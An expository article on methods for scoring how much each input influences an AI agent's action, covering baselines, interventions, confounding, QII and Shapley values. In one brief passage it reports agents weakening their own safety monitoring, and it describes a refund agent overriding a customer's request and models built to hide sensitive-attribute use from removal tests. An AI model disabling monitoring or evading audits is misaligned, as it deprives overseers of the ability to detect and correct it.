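# Measuring how much each input variable influences an AI agent's action

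## What it means for an input to influence an action

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly takes in information about its situation and chooses an action. A mobile robot reads its sensors and either brakes or drives on. A customer-service agent reads a message, looks up the order and decides whether to issue a refund. An agent usually receives many inputs before it acts. An *influence score* is a number that measures how much one of those inputs changed the action or its probability, according to a stated method.

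Two of the many methods for measuring an input's influence can give the same input quite different scores without either being wrong. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out that "importance" covers several notions. An input may be statistically associated with an outcome, it may help predict the outcome, the model's output may depend on it, or the outcome may change when someone intervenes to set the input. They argue that the differences between these notions often matter more than the choice of algorithm for estimating any one of them.

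### Policies, inputs and action probabilities

An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the agent's inputs. An action's probability is the share of times the agent would take it if the same inputs occurred repeatedly. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 and together form the *action distribution*. If a policy always picks the same action for the same inputs, that action has probability 1 and the rest have 0.

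In control problems such as driving, the inputs usually arrive as a fixed set of numbers. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes each state as a list of features, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one of which might be a vehicle's velocity, and writes π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s. Each feature is an *input variable*, a separately identifiable part of what the agent receives. A chess piece on a particular square and a sentence in a prompt are also input variables. The investigator decides where one input variable ends and the next begins, and a single score for a whole document can hide the fact that only one line in it influenced the action.

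An agent that runs on a language model has no fixed set of inputs. It reads text, and the text grows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the input at step t as a history:

H_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t)

Here o₀ is the system prompt or the user's request. The later o's come from outside, such as tool results, retrieved documents and memories. The a's are the agent's earlier actions, which include its written reasoning and its *tool calls*, actions that invoke an outside program, for example to search or make a payment. At step ten, the agent's input therefore includes what it wrote at step nine. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible continuation of H_t.

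An action of this kind is a string of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The model assigns each token a *conditional probability*, which is the probability of that token given all the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole action, which gets small quickly as tokens are added. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.005. Researchers therefore tend to use the logarithm of the probability, or *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so the fifty tokens add up to about −5.27. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the action.

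### Why people ask about one action

Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for news of a delayed shipment and receives a refund instead. The customer may well be pleased, but the business has a reason to object. Nothing has crashed, so searching the log for errors doesn't reveal the problem. The agent had a stored memory of high ratings after earlier refunds, and this memory overrode the customer's request. To correct the agent, its operator has to know that the memory led to the refund, not the customer's wording.

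The usual motive for measuring influence is accountability, which in some settings has legal weight. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, note that the reasons for an algorithm's conclusion may be disputed on legal and ethical grounds. Developers cannot always give those reasons. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks, and that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

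Influence scores can explain only part of why an agent acts as it does. They attribute a given policy's action to its inputs, but they don't explain why training produced a policy that responds to those inputs in that way.

### Three questions behind every score

Janzing and colleagues remark that asking how far an input was responsible for an output makes sense only after one has said what the input should have been instead. For example, a road sign that points right influenced a right turn only in comparison with some alternative, such as a sign that pointed left, a blank sign, or the average sign on that road.

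In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a general account of 26 existing methods that all work by simulating the removal of inputs. They trace this procedure to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case with an otherwise identical case that lacks one circumstance. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they combine the many possible removals into one score per input. For an agent's action, these choices come down to what the investigator removes, what replaces it, and which change counts.

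An input's measured influence can depend on whether it is removed alone or together with others. If two sensors carry the same information, removing either one may leave the action unchanged, while removing both would change it completely. Shapley values are one way to account for this, because they average an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

The second question is which *baseline* the method compares the actual input with. The baseline can be a fixed value such as zero, a random draw from past data, a neutral text, or nothing at all. Occlusion and PredDiff, two of the methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue, both remove inputs one at a time and track the model's prediction. Their scores differ only because occlusion replaces the missing input with zeros, while PredDiff averages over the values that input tends to take given the other inputs.

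A method must also specify which change to measure. Suppose that removing one input cuts an action's probability from 0.9 to 0.45, and that removing another input, in a different situation, cuts a different action's probability from 0.02 to 0.01. The probabilities fall by 0.45 and 0.01, so the first input appears far more influential if we measure the plain difference. On a natural logarithmic scale, both fall by 0.69, because both removals halve the probability. A method might also compare the entire action distribution before and after the removal, for instance by KL divergence, or measure the change in reward instead of the change in the action. The three choices are independent of one another, and Covert and colleagues combined them in new ways to produce more than 60 new methods.

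The three answers also exist for scores based on gradients: the investigator removes an input's exact value, replaces it with a neighbouring value, and measures the slope, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves by a tiny amount. A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of that value. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish an input that makes no difference anywhere from one with no slope at a single point, which is a much weaker condition. For example, a robot two metres from a wall might brake with near certainty whether its distance reading is 2.0 or 2.1, giving a slope of about zero, yet drive on if the reading were changed to 50 metres.

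Observing an agent with all its inputs present may not show how much each one influences its action. Beechey and colleagues imagine a self-driving vehicle at a junction where a sign gives a direction, right, and a distance, 10 miles. Agent A follows the direction and chooses at random when it cannot see one. Agent B turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles", and chooses at random only when it sees neither. With the whole sign in view, both turn right with probability 1, so their logs at this junction would be identical. If the direction is hidden, A's probability of turning right falls to 0.5, while B's stays at 1. The direction was necessary for A to be certain of turning right, but only sufficient for B, and this difference appears only when part of the sign is missing. For most real agents, behaviour with missing inputs is undefined, because a policy specifies only what the agent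 does with all of them. The investigator therefore has to choose what replaces the missing inputs and state that choice, since the score partly depends on it.

### One action or many, the action or what follows

An explanation of a single output is *local*, and an explanation of a model's behaviour across a whole body of data is *global*. For agents, an explanation can also fall between the two by covering a particular sequence of interactions with the environment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain one action in a given situation, such a sequence, or the whole policy.

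A global score can misrepresent how much an input influenced one action. For example, a robot's emergency-stop signal might be on in one step out of 10,000 and always make the robot stop when it otherwise would not have. On that step, switching the signal off changes the probability of stopping from 1 to 0. Averaged over all steps, the change is only 0.0001, so the signal would rank near the bottom by average influence. An average can also give a high rank to an input that usually matters but did not affect the action in question.

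A second distinction is between an action and its consequences. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions about those outcomes, and they criticise earlier work for often conflating them. Their road-sign example shows why these should be kept separate. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, the left and right routes are equally long, so the total reward to come, or *return*, is 8 either way. The sign determines which way agent A turns but doesn't affect the return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. Agent A can expect a return of 9 if it sees the arrow and 4 if it has to choose at random without it, so here the sign affects both the action and the return.

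An input can influence a prediction without influencing the agent's action. Agent A does not use the distance on the sign, but a passenger might use it to estimate the arrival time. A misprint in the distance would then make the passenger's estimate wrong without changing the route. Similarly, a score that measures how much an input changes an estimate of the return, even an estimate the agent itself computes, does not necessarily measure how much the input influences the action.

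### Intervention and confounding

Records of behaviour show which inputs and actions occur together, but they do not, on their own, show which inputs the policy uses. *Confounding* occurs when an input and an action are associated because both depend on something else. An *intervention* removes confounding by setting the input to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, while leaving the policy unchanged. The standard notation is do(X = x), which distinguishes setting X to x from observing that X equals x.

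A well-known example comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two such programs that learn to drive from camera images. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both programs fit the demonstrations well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is on. The human driver was braking for pedestrians, but the light and the braking went together in the recordings because what had happened a moment earlier, including the driver's previous action, affected both the light and the driver's next action.

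If someone switches the light on by hand, the human driver carries on as before, so the light has no influence on the human's braking. The first program brakes, which shows that its policy depends on the light, so a sound influence score for that program should be high. Two drivers with very different policies can therefore leave nearly the same record, and this intervention distinguishes them.

A program can also match recorded actions more closely and still drive worse. de Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results in which one program received the car's past positions and another did not. The program with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38). According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), this problem remains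 a hazard of imitation learning. Its examples include driving policies that receive their own speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

Anyone who can run the policy can intervene easily by feeding in a different input. Janzing and colleagues usefully distinguish the true features of an object from the values that go into the algorithm. Those values cause the algorithm's output in a technical sense, however the features behind them are related outside the computer. Changing the values therefore supports a narrower claim than changing the features would. Changing a lamp reading in the robot's input shows what the policy does with that reading, whereas unscrewing the actual lamp might also change how people nearby behave, and so what the other sensors detect.

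### A robot, a sensor and a lamp

For example, a robot might have two inputs, an obstacle sensor X and a warning lamp Y. Each is on half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. They tend to agree because both respond to obstacles, though imperfectly and by separate mechanisms. Braking does not turn on the lamp, whereas it did turn on the dashboard light in the earlier example.

The policy reads only X. It brakes with probability 0.9 when X is on and 0.1 when X is off. The 80% agreement splits evenly between "both on" and "both off", and the remaining 20% splits evenly between the two ways of disagreeing, which gives four states:

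| Obstacle sensor X | Warning lamp Y | Probability of the state | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| on | off | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| off | on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The third column describes the robot's surroundings, and the fourth describes its policy. The third column alone is enough to calculate conditional probabilities for the inputs. For example, the lamp is on with probability 0.5, and the lamp and sensor are both on with probability 0.4, so the sensor is on in 80% of the cases in which the lamp is on.

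In the case to be explained, both inputs are on and the robot brakes. In the robot's log, the lamp and the braking tend to occur together because the lamp tends to be on when the sensor is. But flipping the lamp input, Y, never changes the probability of braking, in this state or any other. We therefore know that the policy does not use Y, so a method that gives Y a nonzero score is measuring something else.

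## Conditional action probabilities, observed and under intervention

The simplest evidence about an agent is a log, a list of steps that gives the inputs the agent received and the action it took at each one. Counting is enough to estimate how likely an action is when one input has a particular value:

P(a | Xᵢ = x) ≈ (number of steps with Xᵢ = x and action a) / (number of steps with Xᵢ = x)

The calculation doesn't require access to the policy, so it works for any agent, including human drivers. Its weakness is that other inputs may change along with Xᵢ.

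### The lamp in the log and the lamp set by hand

Suppose the log of the robot with the obstacle sensor X and the warning lamp Y covers 1,000 steps, in exactly the proportions given earlier. The lamp is on in 500 of them. In 400 of these the sensor is on as well, and the robot brakes 360 times. In the other 100 the sensor is off, and the robot brakes 10 times. That makes 370 brakings in 500 steps, or 0.74. With the lamp off, the count is 90 + 40 = 130 brakings in 500 steps, or 0.26. As a formula:

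P(brake | Y = y) = Σₓ π(brake | x, y) · P(X = x | Y = y)

With the lamp on, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Taking the difference between 0.74 and 0.26 as the lamp's influence would give 0.48, although the policy never reads the lamp.

A longer log makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The standard error falls from about 0.02 with 500 lamp-on steps to about 0.0006 with 500,000, but the estimate still converges to 0.74. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a similar limit in training. Where a program can reproduce part of the recorded action by copying one of its inputs, this shortcut is an exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data cannot remove it.

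Now suppose someone sets the lamp input by hand. The sensor goes on responding to obstacles as before and is on half the time, whatever the lamp shows:

P(brake | do(Y = y)) = Σₓ π(brake | x, y) · P(X = x)

This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, whether the lamp is on or off. The two formulas use the same policy and differ only in how they weight the sensor's values. The observed probability weights each value by how often it occurs when the lamp is on, while the interventional probability weights it by how often it occurs overall.

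| Input | Observed probability of braking, input on / off | Probability when someone sets the input, on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensor X | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Warning lamp Y | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The two columns agree for the sensor because the only other input, the lamp, has no effect on braking. The log therefore gives the correct influence for the sensor but not for the lamp, and neither input's pair of counts is enough to tell whether the log is correct for that input.

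The observed figures also depend on where the robot works. In a building where lamp and sensor agree 95% of the time, the same policy would brake in 86% of lamp-on steps and 14% of lamp-off steps, but the lamp's two interventional probabilities would still be equal. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, the lamp is statistically relevant to braking on its own but irrelevant once the sensor's value is known. It is also functionally and causally irrelevant.

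### Quantitative Input Influence

A method for scoring inputs by intervention came from research on automated decisions about people. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, consider a program that helps a moving company choose whom to hire. Its inputs include each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the decision. Which of the two the program uses matters legally, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

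In one example, an analyst finds that a hiring program approves 20% of the women. She replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number approved doesn't change. She then restores gender, replaces the women's lifting scores instead, and sees a 20% increase in women's hiring. Gender was associated with rejection, but the program rejected women because of their lifting scores.

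Quantitative Input Influence, or QII, turns this procedure into a score. It compares some quantity of interest before and after replacing input i with an independent draw from that input's overall distribution. Where the quantity is the probability of one action in one situation, the score is

QII(i) = π(a | x) − Σᵤ P(Xᵢ = u) · π(a | x with xᵢ replaced by u)

All other inputs keep their actual values. The new value of input i is drawn independently of them, which breaks any correlation between them and input i. When both of the robot's inputs are on, the probability of braking is 0.9. Randomizing the lamp leaves it at 0.9, so the lamp's QII is 0. Randomizing the sensor, which is then on half the time, lowers the probability to 0.5, so the sensor's QII is 0.4. If the analyst had always switched the sensor off, the probability would have dropped by 0.8. Datta and colleagues also allow such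 fixed replacements, and choosing between them and random ones is part of choosing a baseline.

One comparison of QII with measures of association used classifiers trained on survey data to predict whether a young person had ever been arrested. Each type of classifier was trained once with gender among the inputs and once without it. For a support vector machine, the correlation between gender and the prediction rose from 0.247 to 0.260 when gender was removed, because other inputs carried much the same information. Gender's QII fell from 0.149 to 0, but this follows from the definition once gender is not an input. The correlation is the more informative result, because it barely reflected whether the classifier had access to gender.

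Computing QII takes time because it requires running the model many times. Datta and colleagues calculated that 37,000 random samples keep an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with at least 95% probability, however large the dataset. Computing average scores from that many samples took about a second for three of their four types of classifier, but more than five minutes for the support vector machine, which is slow to run.

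A more serious limitation is that QII replaces one input at a time. For more than half of the 19,537 people an income classifier had assessed, replacing any one input alone would have left the result unchanged. For example, a program that approves only applicants who are both old and rich will still reject someone young and poor if only their age or only their wealth is raised, so both inputs score zero. Replacing sets of inputs and dividing the effect among them by Shapley values deals with this problem.

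### What it means to drop an input

A common way to fill in for dropped inputs is to average the action probability over values that they might have had. If x_S stands for the inputs that stay and X_R for the dropped ones, there are two candidates:

Conditional average: E[π(a | x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Unconditional average: E[π(a | x_S, X_R)]

The conditional average takes the dropped inputs' values only from steps where the remaining inputs had their current values, while the unconditional average takes them from all steps. If we drop the robot's sensor and keep the lamp on, the conditional average is 0.74 and the unconditional average is 0.5. These are the observed and interventional probabilities from before, because dropping the sensor from a two-input policy is the same calculation as setting the lamp.

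Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional average is the right one. They reason that the values fed into an algorithm cause its output, so keeping x_S while dropping the other inputs amounts to setting the inputs in S from outside. This cuts the link between the inputs in S and whatever normally determines them, so their values carry no information about the dropped inputs. The dropped inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution. The unconditional average is taken over that distribution, so it equals the expected output under do(X_S = x_S).

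Janzing and colleagues were criticizing SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values. Its designers had defined the removal of inputs by the conditional average, but used the unconditional average as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the unconditional average should have been the definition. Other researchers were then developing better estimates of the conditional average, and by their argument those estimates made the scores worse.

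Suppose two binary inputs are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the output copies the first. If we fix only the second input and average the output over the first, the conditional average equals the second input's value, 0 or 1, even though the output doesn't depend on that input. The unconditional average stays at ½. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) works out how large the misplaced credit can be in a linear model with two standardised inputs. If their correlation is 0.8, both have the value 1, and only one has any weight in the model, Shapley values based on conditional averages give the unused input 40% of the credit. He shows that, with two inputs, these values are the average of the results from assuming that the first input causes the second and from assuming the reverse. He calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for this reason.

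Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on simulated data with 3 and 10 inputs and on measurements from smartphone sensors. They used linear models and took the correct score of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Scores from unconditional averages came much closer to this standard than conditional scores did. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that in a linear model the unconditional method yields exactly this product. The tests therefore show that the software computes what it should and that conditional scores differ noticeably, but they give someone who doubts the standard no reason to prefer unconditional scores.

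An unconditional average supports a causal claim about the policy. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn against reading it as a claim about the world. For example, raising the ice-cream sales figure given to a program that predicts drownings may well raise its prediction, even though ice-cream sales don't cause drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, an input's average effect on a prediction is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data precisely, the data must reflect the causal structure faithfully, no relevant variable can be missing, and no input can be a consequence of the outcome. These conditions are unnecessary for an agent's own action, since the action is the output. They matter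 if the agent learned from human demonstrations and one wants to know what caused the humans to act as they did.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that unconditional averages also leave out any effect that one input has through another. The robot's lamp and sensor share a cause but don't affect each other, so there is no such effect to leave out. If the lamp's light could trigger the sensor, switching on the actual lamp would make the robot brake more often, but changing only the lamp reading in its input would still not affect its braking.

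### What conditional averages show

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's designers, replied that both averages are meaningful and that the choice depends on whether the explanation is meant to be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with an applicant who has been refused a bank loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from a peer-to-peer lender to predict who would default, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of score. They then replaced up to ten of the inputs, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking from unconditional averages. The ranking from conditional averages had placed some inputs high because they were correlated with important ones, and changing these correlated inputs did little.

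For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model of a type that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional averages recovered more of the 40 than ranking by unconditional averages, because a causal gene that the model ignored could still score well if it was correlated with genes the model used. This is useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory. However, unconditional averages improved by a similar amount when they switched to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

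Credit for unused inputs can be useful, although Janzing and colleagues treat it as a failure. Chen and colleagues found that conditional averages gave credit to body mass index in a model of five-year mortality that did not receive it, because body mass index correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. An auditor could use the same method to check whether the remaining inputs still reveal a sensitive attribute that a developer has removed.

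Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability theory for the conditional average. If we treat the output with some inputs missing as the probability of the action given the remaining inputs, only the conditional average obeys the laws of probability for the actual distribution of inputs. In the robot's log, the lamp is on in half the steps and the robot brakes in 74% of those, so both happen in 37% of steps. Replacing 74% with 50% would wrongly give 25%. The conditional average is also the choice that connects removal methods to information measures such as mutual information. But Covert and colleagues accept that it can make an input look important when the model doesn't use it, and they suggest interventional methods for people who want to understand the model's mechanism.

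So a bystander who sees only the lamp should predict braking with probability 0.74, but that is the wrong number for an engineer who wants to know whether disconnecting the lamp would change anything. Conditional averaging also understates the sensor's influence. Dropping the sensor lowers the braking probability from 0.9 to 0.74, a fall of 0.16, compared with a fall of 0.4 under unconditional averaging. The fall is smaller because the lit lamp makes it likely that the missing sensor value was "on".

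Explanations of agents nevertheless often use conditional averages. Beechey and colleagues define an action's probability under partial information as a conditional average over the states that the agent visits under its policy. *ReShap* (2026) adopts the same definition because crude masking can produce states unlike any it has met, where the agent's behaviour may tell us little. Unconditional averaging has the same problem. For example, Rozenfeld notes that drawing age and licence independently can produce a person under 16 with a driving licence. He regards this as a practical difficulty with sparse data and poor extrapolation, not a flaw in the principle. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses unconditional replacement by default and separately checks what conditional replacement would change.

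The dispute disappears when the inputs are independent. Knowing some inputs then gives no information about the others, so the conditional and unconditional distributions of the dropped inputs are identical, and the two averages agree for every policy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the averages agree for every policy only in this case. Particular scores can still coincide when inputs are dependent, and both are 0.9 for the robot's sensor, but nobody can rely on this without knowing the policy. An investigator can also create independence by assigning an input's value at random during operation, and can then find the interventional probability of each action for that input by counting.

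### What a log can establish without experiments

A log can sometimes replace an experiment. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that if the record contains every input the policy used, and no hidden factor affects both the action and other variables, the action's conditional probability given all those inputs is the policy itself. The robot's full log meets these conditions. Among steps with the sensor on, the robot brakes 90% of the time with the lamp on (360 of 400) and 90% with it off (90 of 100). With the sensor off, it brakes 10% of the time for either lamp setting. Putting these shares into the interventional formula gives a braking probability of 0.5 for both lamp settings, without any intervention on the lamp.

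Even a complete list of inputs is not enough to identify their influence from the log if some combinations never occur. If the lamp and sensor had always agreed, we could not tell from the log which one the robot reads. Neither input would add information once the other was known, so a test of added information would classify both as irrelevant, even though the robot brakes in response to one of them.

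Inputs missing from the log cause a more serious problem. Suppose the log records the lamp and the braking but omits the sensor. A different robot that reads only the lamp, and brakes with probability 0.74 when it is on and 0.26 when it is off, would produce the same pattern in the log. No analysis of those two columns can distinguish the robots, but flipping the lamp a few dozen times would distinguish them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road in this way, as a hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the brake light.

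An omitted input can also hide a real influence. Zhang and colleagues use the example of driving data filmed by drones, which include the speeds and positions of cars but not the tail light of the car in front, to which the driver also responds. In a simplified version, the position signal and the tail light are each 0 or 1, and the driver accelerates exactly when the two are equal. They are equal half the time whatever the position signal is, so the log shows acceleration in 50% of cases for both values of the signal, as if it had no influence. Yet flipping the signal while the tail light stays the same would reverse the driver's decision every time. An imitator that reproduces the recorded 50% matches the log perfectly but earns half the driver's reward. Averaging over the tail light unconditionally would also give 50%. QII detects the influence because it holds the tail light at its actual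 value, but the investigator must know about the tail light and be able to query the driver.

Other recorded variables can sometimes make up for a missing input. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives the standard formula for this. If the log contains all the direct causes of an input, one can compare actions within each combination of those causes, then average the results, weighted by how often each combination occurs. For the robot, a record of whether an obstacle was actually present would be enough. The lamp makes no difference to braking among steps with an obstacle or among steps without one. This assumes that the lamp and the sensor share no other cause, which one cannot confirm from the log alone.

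Adding every available variable is not a safe substitute for such knowledge. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a case in which a recorded variable depends on two hidden variables, one that the expert responds to and one that affects the outcome. Comparing only steps with the same value of the recorded variable creates an association between the two hidden variables. Similarly, fires and drills may be unrelated, but when an alarm that goes off for both is ringing, learning that there is no drill makes a fire more likely.

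Accurate prediction of unseen log entries also does not prove that an analysis has found the inputs that influence the agent's action. The driving program that received the car's past positions was one counterexample, and de Haan and colleagues found another in the video game Pong, with a program that received the previous action. They addressed the problem by intervening, either asking the expert what to do in selected states or letting candidate policies act and comparing their rewards.

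An operator can often record a language-model agent's whole input, since it consists of the text in the agent's history. No input variable then has to be left out, but counting actions in the log still cannot estimate their probabilities well, because long histories almost never repeat and the log usually holds only one action for each. The complete record is still valuable because an investigator can use its exact text to run the model again with one part changed.

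## Choosing a baseline for a removed input

Rerunning a policy without one of its inputs always means replacing that input with something else. Even deleting a sentence from a prompt creates a new text, because the sentences on either side are now adjacent. The influence score compares the actual input with its replacement.

### One sensor, several scores

In the braking example, the obstacle sensor's influence is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the baseline is "off" and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it is a random draw from the log. Someone who suspects a false alarm wants the first number, because it compares what the robot did with what it would have done if the sensor had detected nothing. The second number shows how far this reading moved the robot from its usual behaviour.

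With a random draw, the measured influence also depends on where the robot works. In an emptier building, where the sensor is on in only 10% of steps, the average probability of braking is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the same reading has an influence of 0.72 under the same policy. Some methods avoid this by choosing evenly among all possible values, which gives 0.4 in both buildings. LIME, a widely used explanation program, replaces a categorical input only with values other than the actual one, according to Covert and colleagues. Because this sensor has two values and is currently on, the replacement is always "off" and the influence is 0.8.

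Zero is a common fixed baseline, but it isn't necessarily neutral. For this sensor it means that the way is clear, but for a distance sensor it would mean that the robot is touching an obstacle. A fixed baseline also misses the influence of any input that already has the baseline value. When the sensor is off, the robot drives on with probability 0.9 because of that reading, but the sensor scores zero because replacing "off" with "off" changes nothing. With a random draw, the sensor scores 0.4 here too.

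Now suppose the investigator enters −1, a code that the robot never received in training, to stand for a missing reading. Here are three programs that behave identically whenever the sensor reads 0 or 1:

| How the program sets the probability of braking | Influence against 0 | Influence against 0.5 | Influence against −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if the reading is 1, otherwise 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
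| 0.1 if the reading is 0, otherwise 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 + 0.8 × the reading, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

No training example distinguishes the programs, so which one the robot ends up with depends on incidental details of how its developers built it. A score computed with −1 as the baseline measures the effect of those details. The average reading, 0.5, has the same problem as a baseline, because a sensor that is either on or off never reports 0.5.

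### Replacing parts of images and text

For images, investigators can also blur a patch, extend the neighbouring pixels over it, or have a generative model fill it with something realistic. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove an input, because the blurred patch still depends on the original content. A large object such as a mountain remains visible. The patch's score therefore reflects its fine detail more than its presence. Using a realistic filling measures how much the action depended on the original content compared with other content that could plausibly have been there.

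An investigator can delete words from a text input, but the remaining text may then be false. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of a prompt containing "Age: 50". Deleting the "5" leaves a person aged 0, and the model reacts to the absurd age. *TabSHAP* therefore removes the whole field at once. Deletion also shortens the text, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs insert a filler token instead to keep the length stable.

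Deleting an input can affect an agent differently from replacing it with a placeholder, because a placeholder can make the omission easier to notice. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify the lines missing from a document, and the omissions were easier to find when placeholders, such as a row of underscores, marked them. An agent that notices a gap may respond to the gap itself, for instance by searching for the missing input, and the influence score then includes that response.

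Researchers have not agreed on what should replace a removed input in a language model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that replaces sentences with the token that marks the end of a text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids such tokens where it can, because they may attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a test on models that read both images and text blurs the image patches and replaces the words with padding tokens, which normally only make texts equally long. A blurred patch keeps some of its content but a replaced word keeps none, so a patch and a word with equal scores in such a test may not have had equal influence.

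### Inputs unlike any in training

The error code −1 is a simple example of an *out-of-distribution* input, one from outside the distribution of the model's training data. One objection to such inputs is that the investigator cannot tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input was unusual. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this objection too weak because, for a given trained model, the cause is clear. The investigator replaced the input, and the output changed.

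Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data about the input, when it may not. They imagine a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word, the investigator replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Every word's score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in that training. This output depends largely on the model's design and the random numbers that set its initial weights, so two developers with the same data could get different scores for the same word. Each score would still correctly describe the effect of one replacement on one model, but it would reflect little of what the model had learned.

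Researchers disagree about whether a mask token is a good baseline. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends one, arguing that zeros and averages add artificial signals. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses a mask token, but for a model that saw it many times in training, and notes that ordinary language models have not been trained with such a baseline. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report that masking makes ordinary language models produce degenerate output. The evidence therefore supports using a mask token only with models that learned to treat it as missing information.

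Strange inputs can also push a model consistently in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this *missingness bias* and measure it by how far the frequencies of the predicted labels shift when random parts of the inputs are missing. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but the label changes to "healthy" when parts of the image away from the tumour are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. A removal score would attribute the diagnosis to those irrelevant parts.

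Part of such a shift can be legitimate. If 60% of scans are healthy, a perfect classifier given no image information will label every scan "healthy", so its label frequencies will shift too. The tumour example is stronger evidence of a fault, because the relevant part of the image was still present. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a developer could exploit this weakness by building a model whose outputs look unbiased when parts of the input are missing, so that removal tests fail to reveal its use of race or gender.

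### Remedies

One remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a copy of every text that keeps only 5% to 50% of its tokens, with the correct answer unchanged. The resulting models handled missing words much better and lost an average of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over six datasets. They found that this helped more than choosing among five ways of removing a word. However, this training has to happen before the agent acts, because retraining it afterwards produces a new policy, and scores for the new policy don't explain what the old one did. Basu and Chakraborty similarly argue that a method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs shows how the model would behave if it could interpret them, whereas an auditor wants to know about the model in use.

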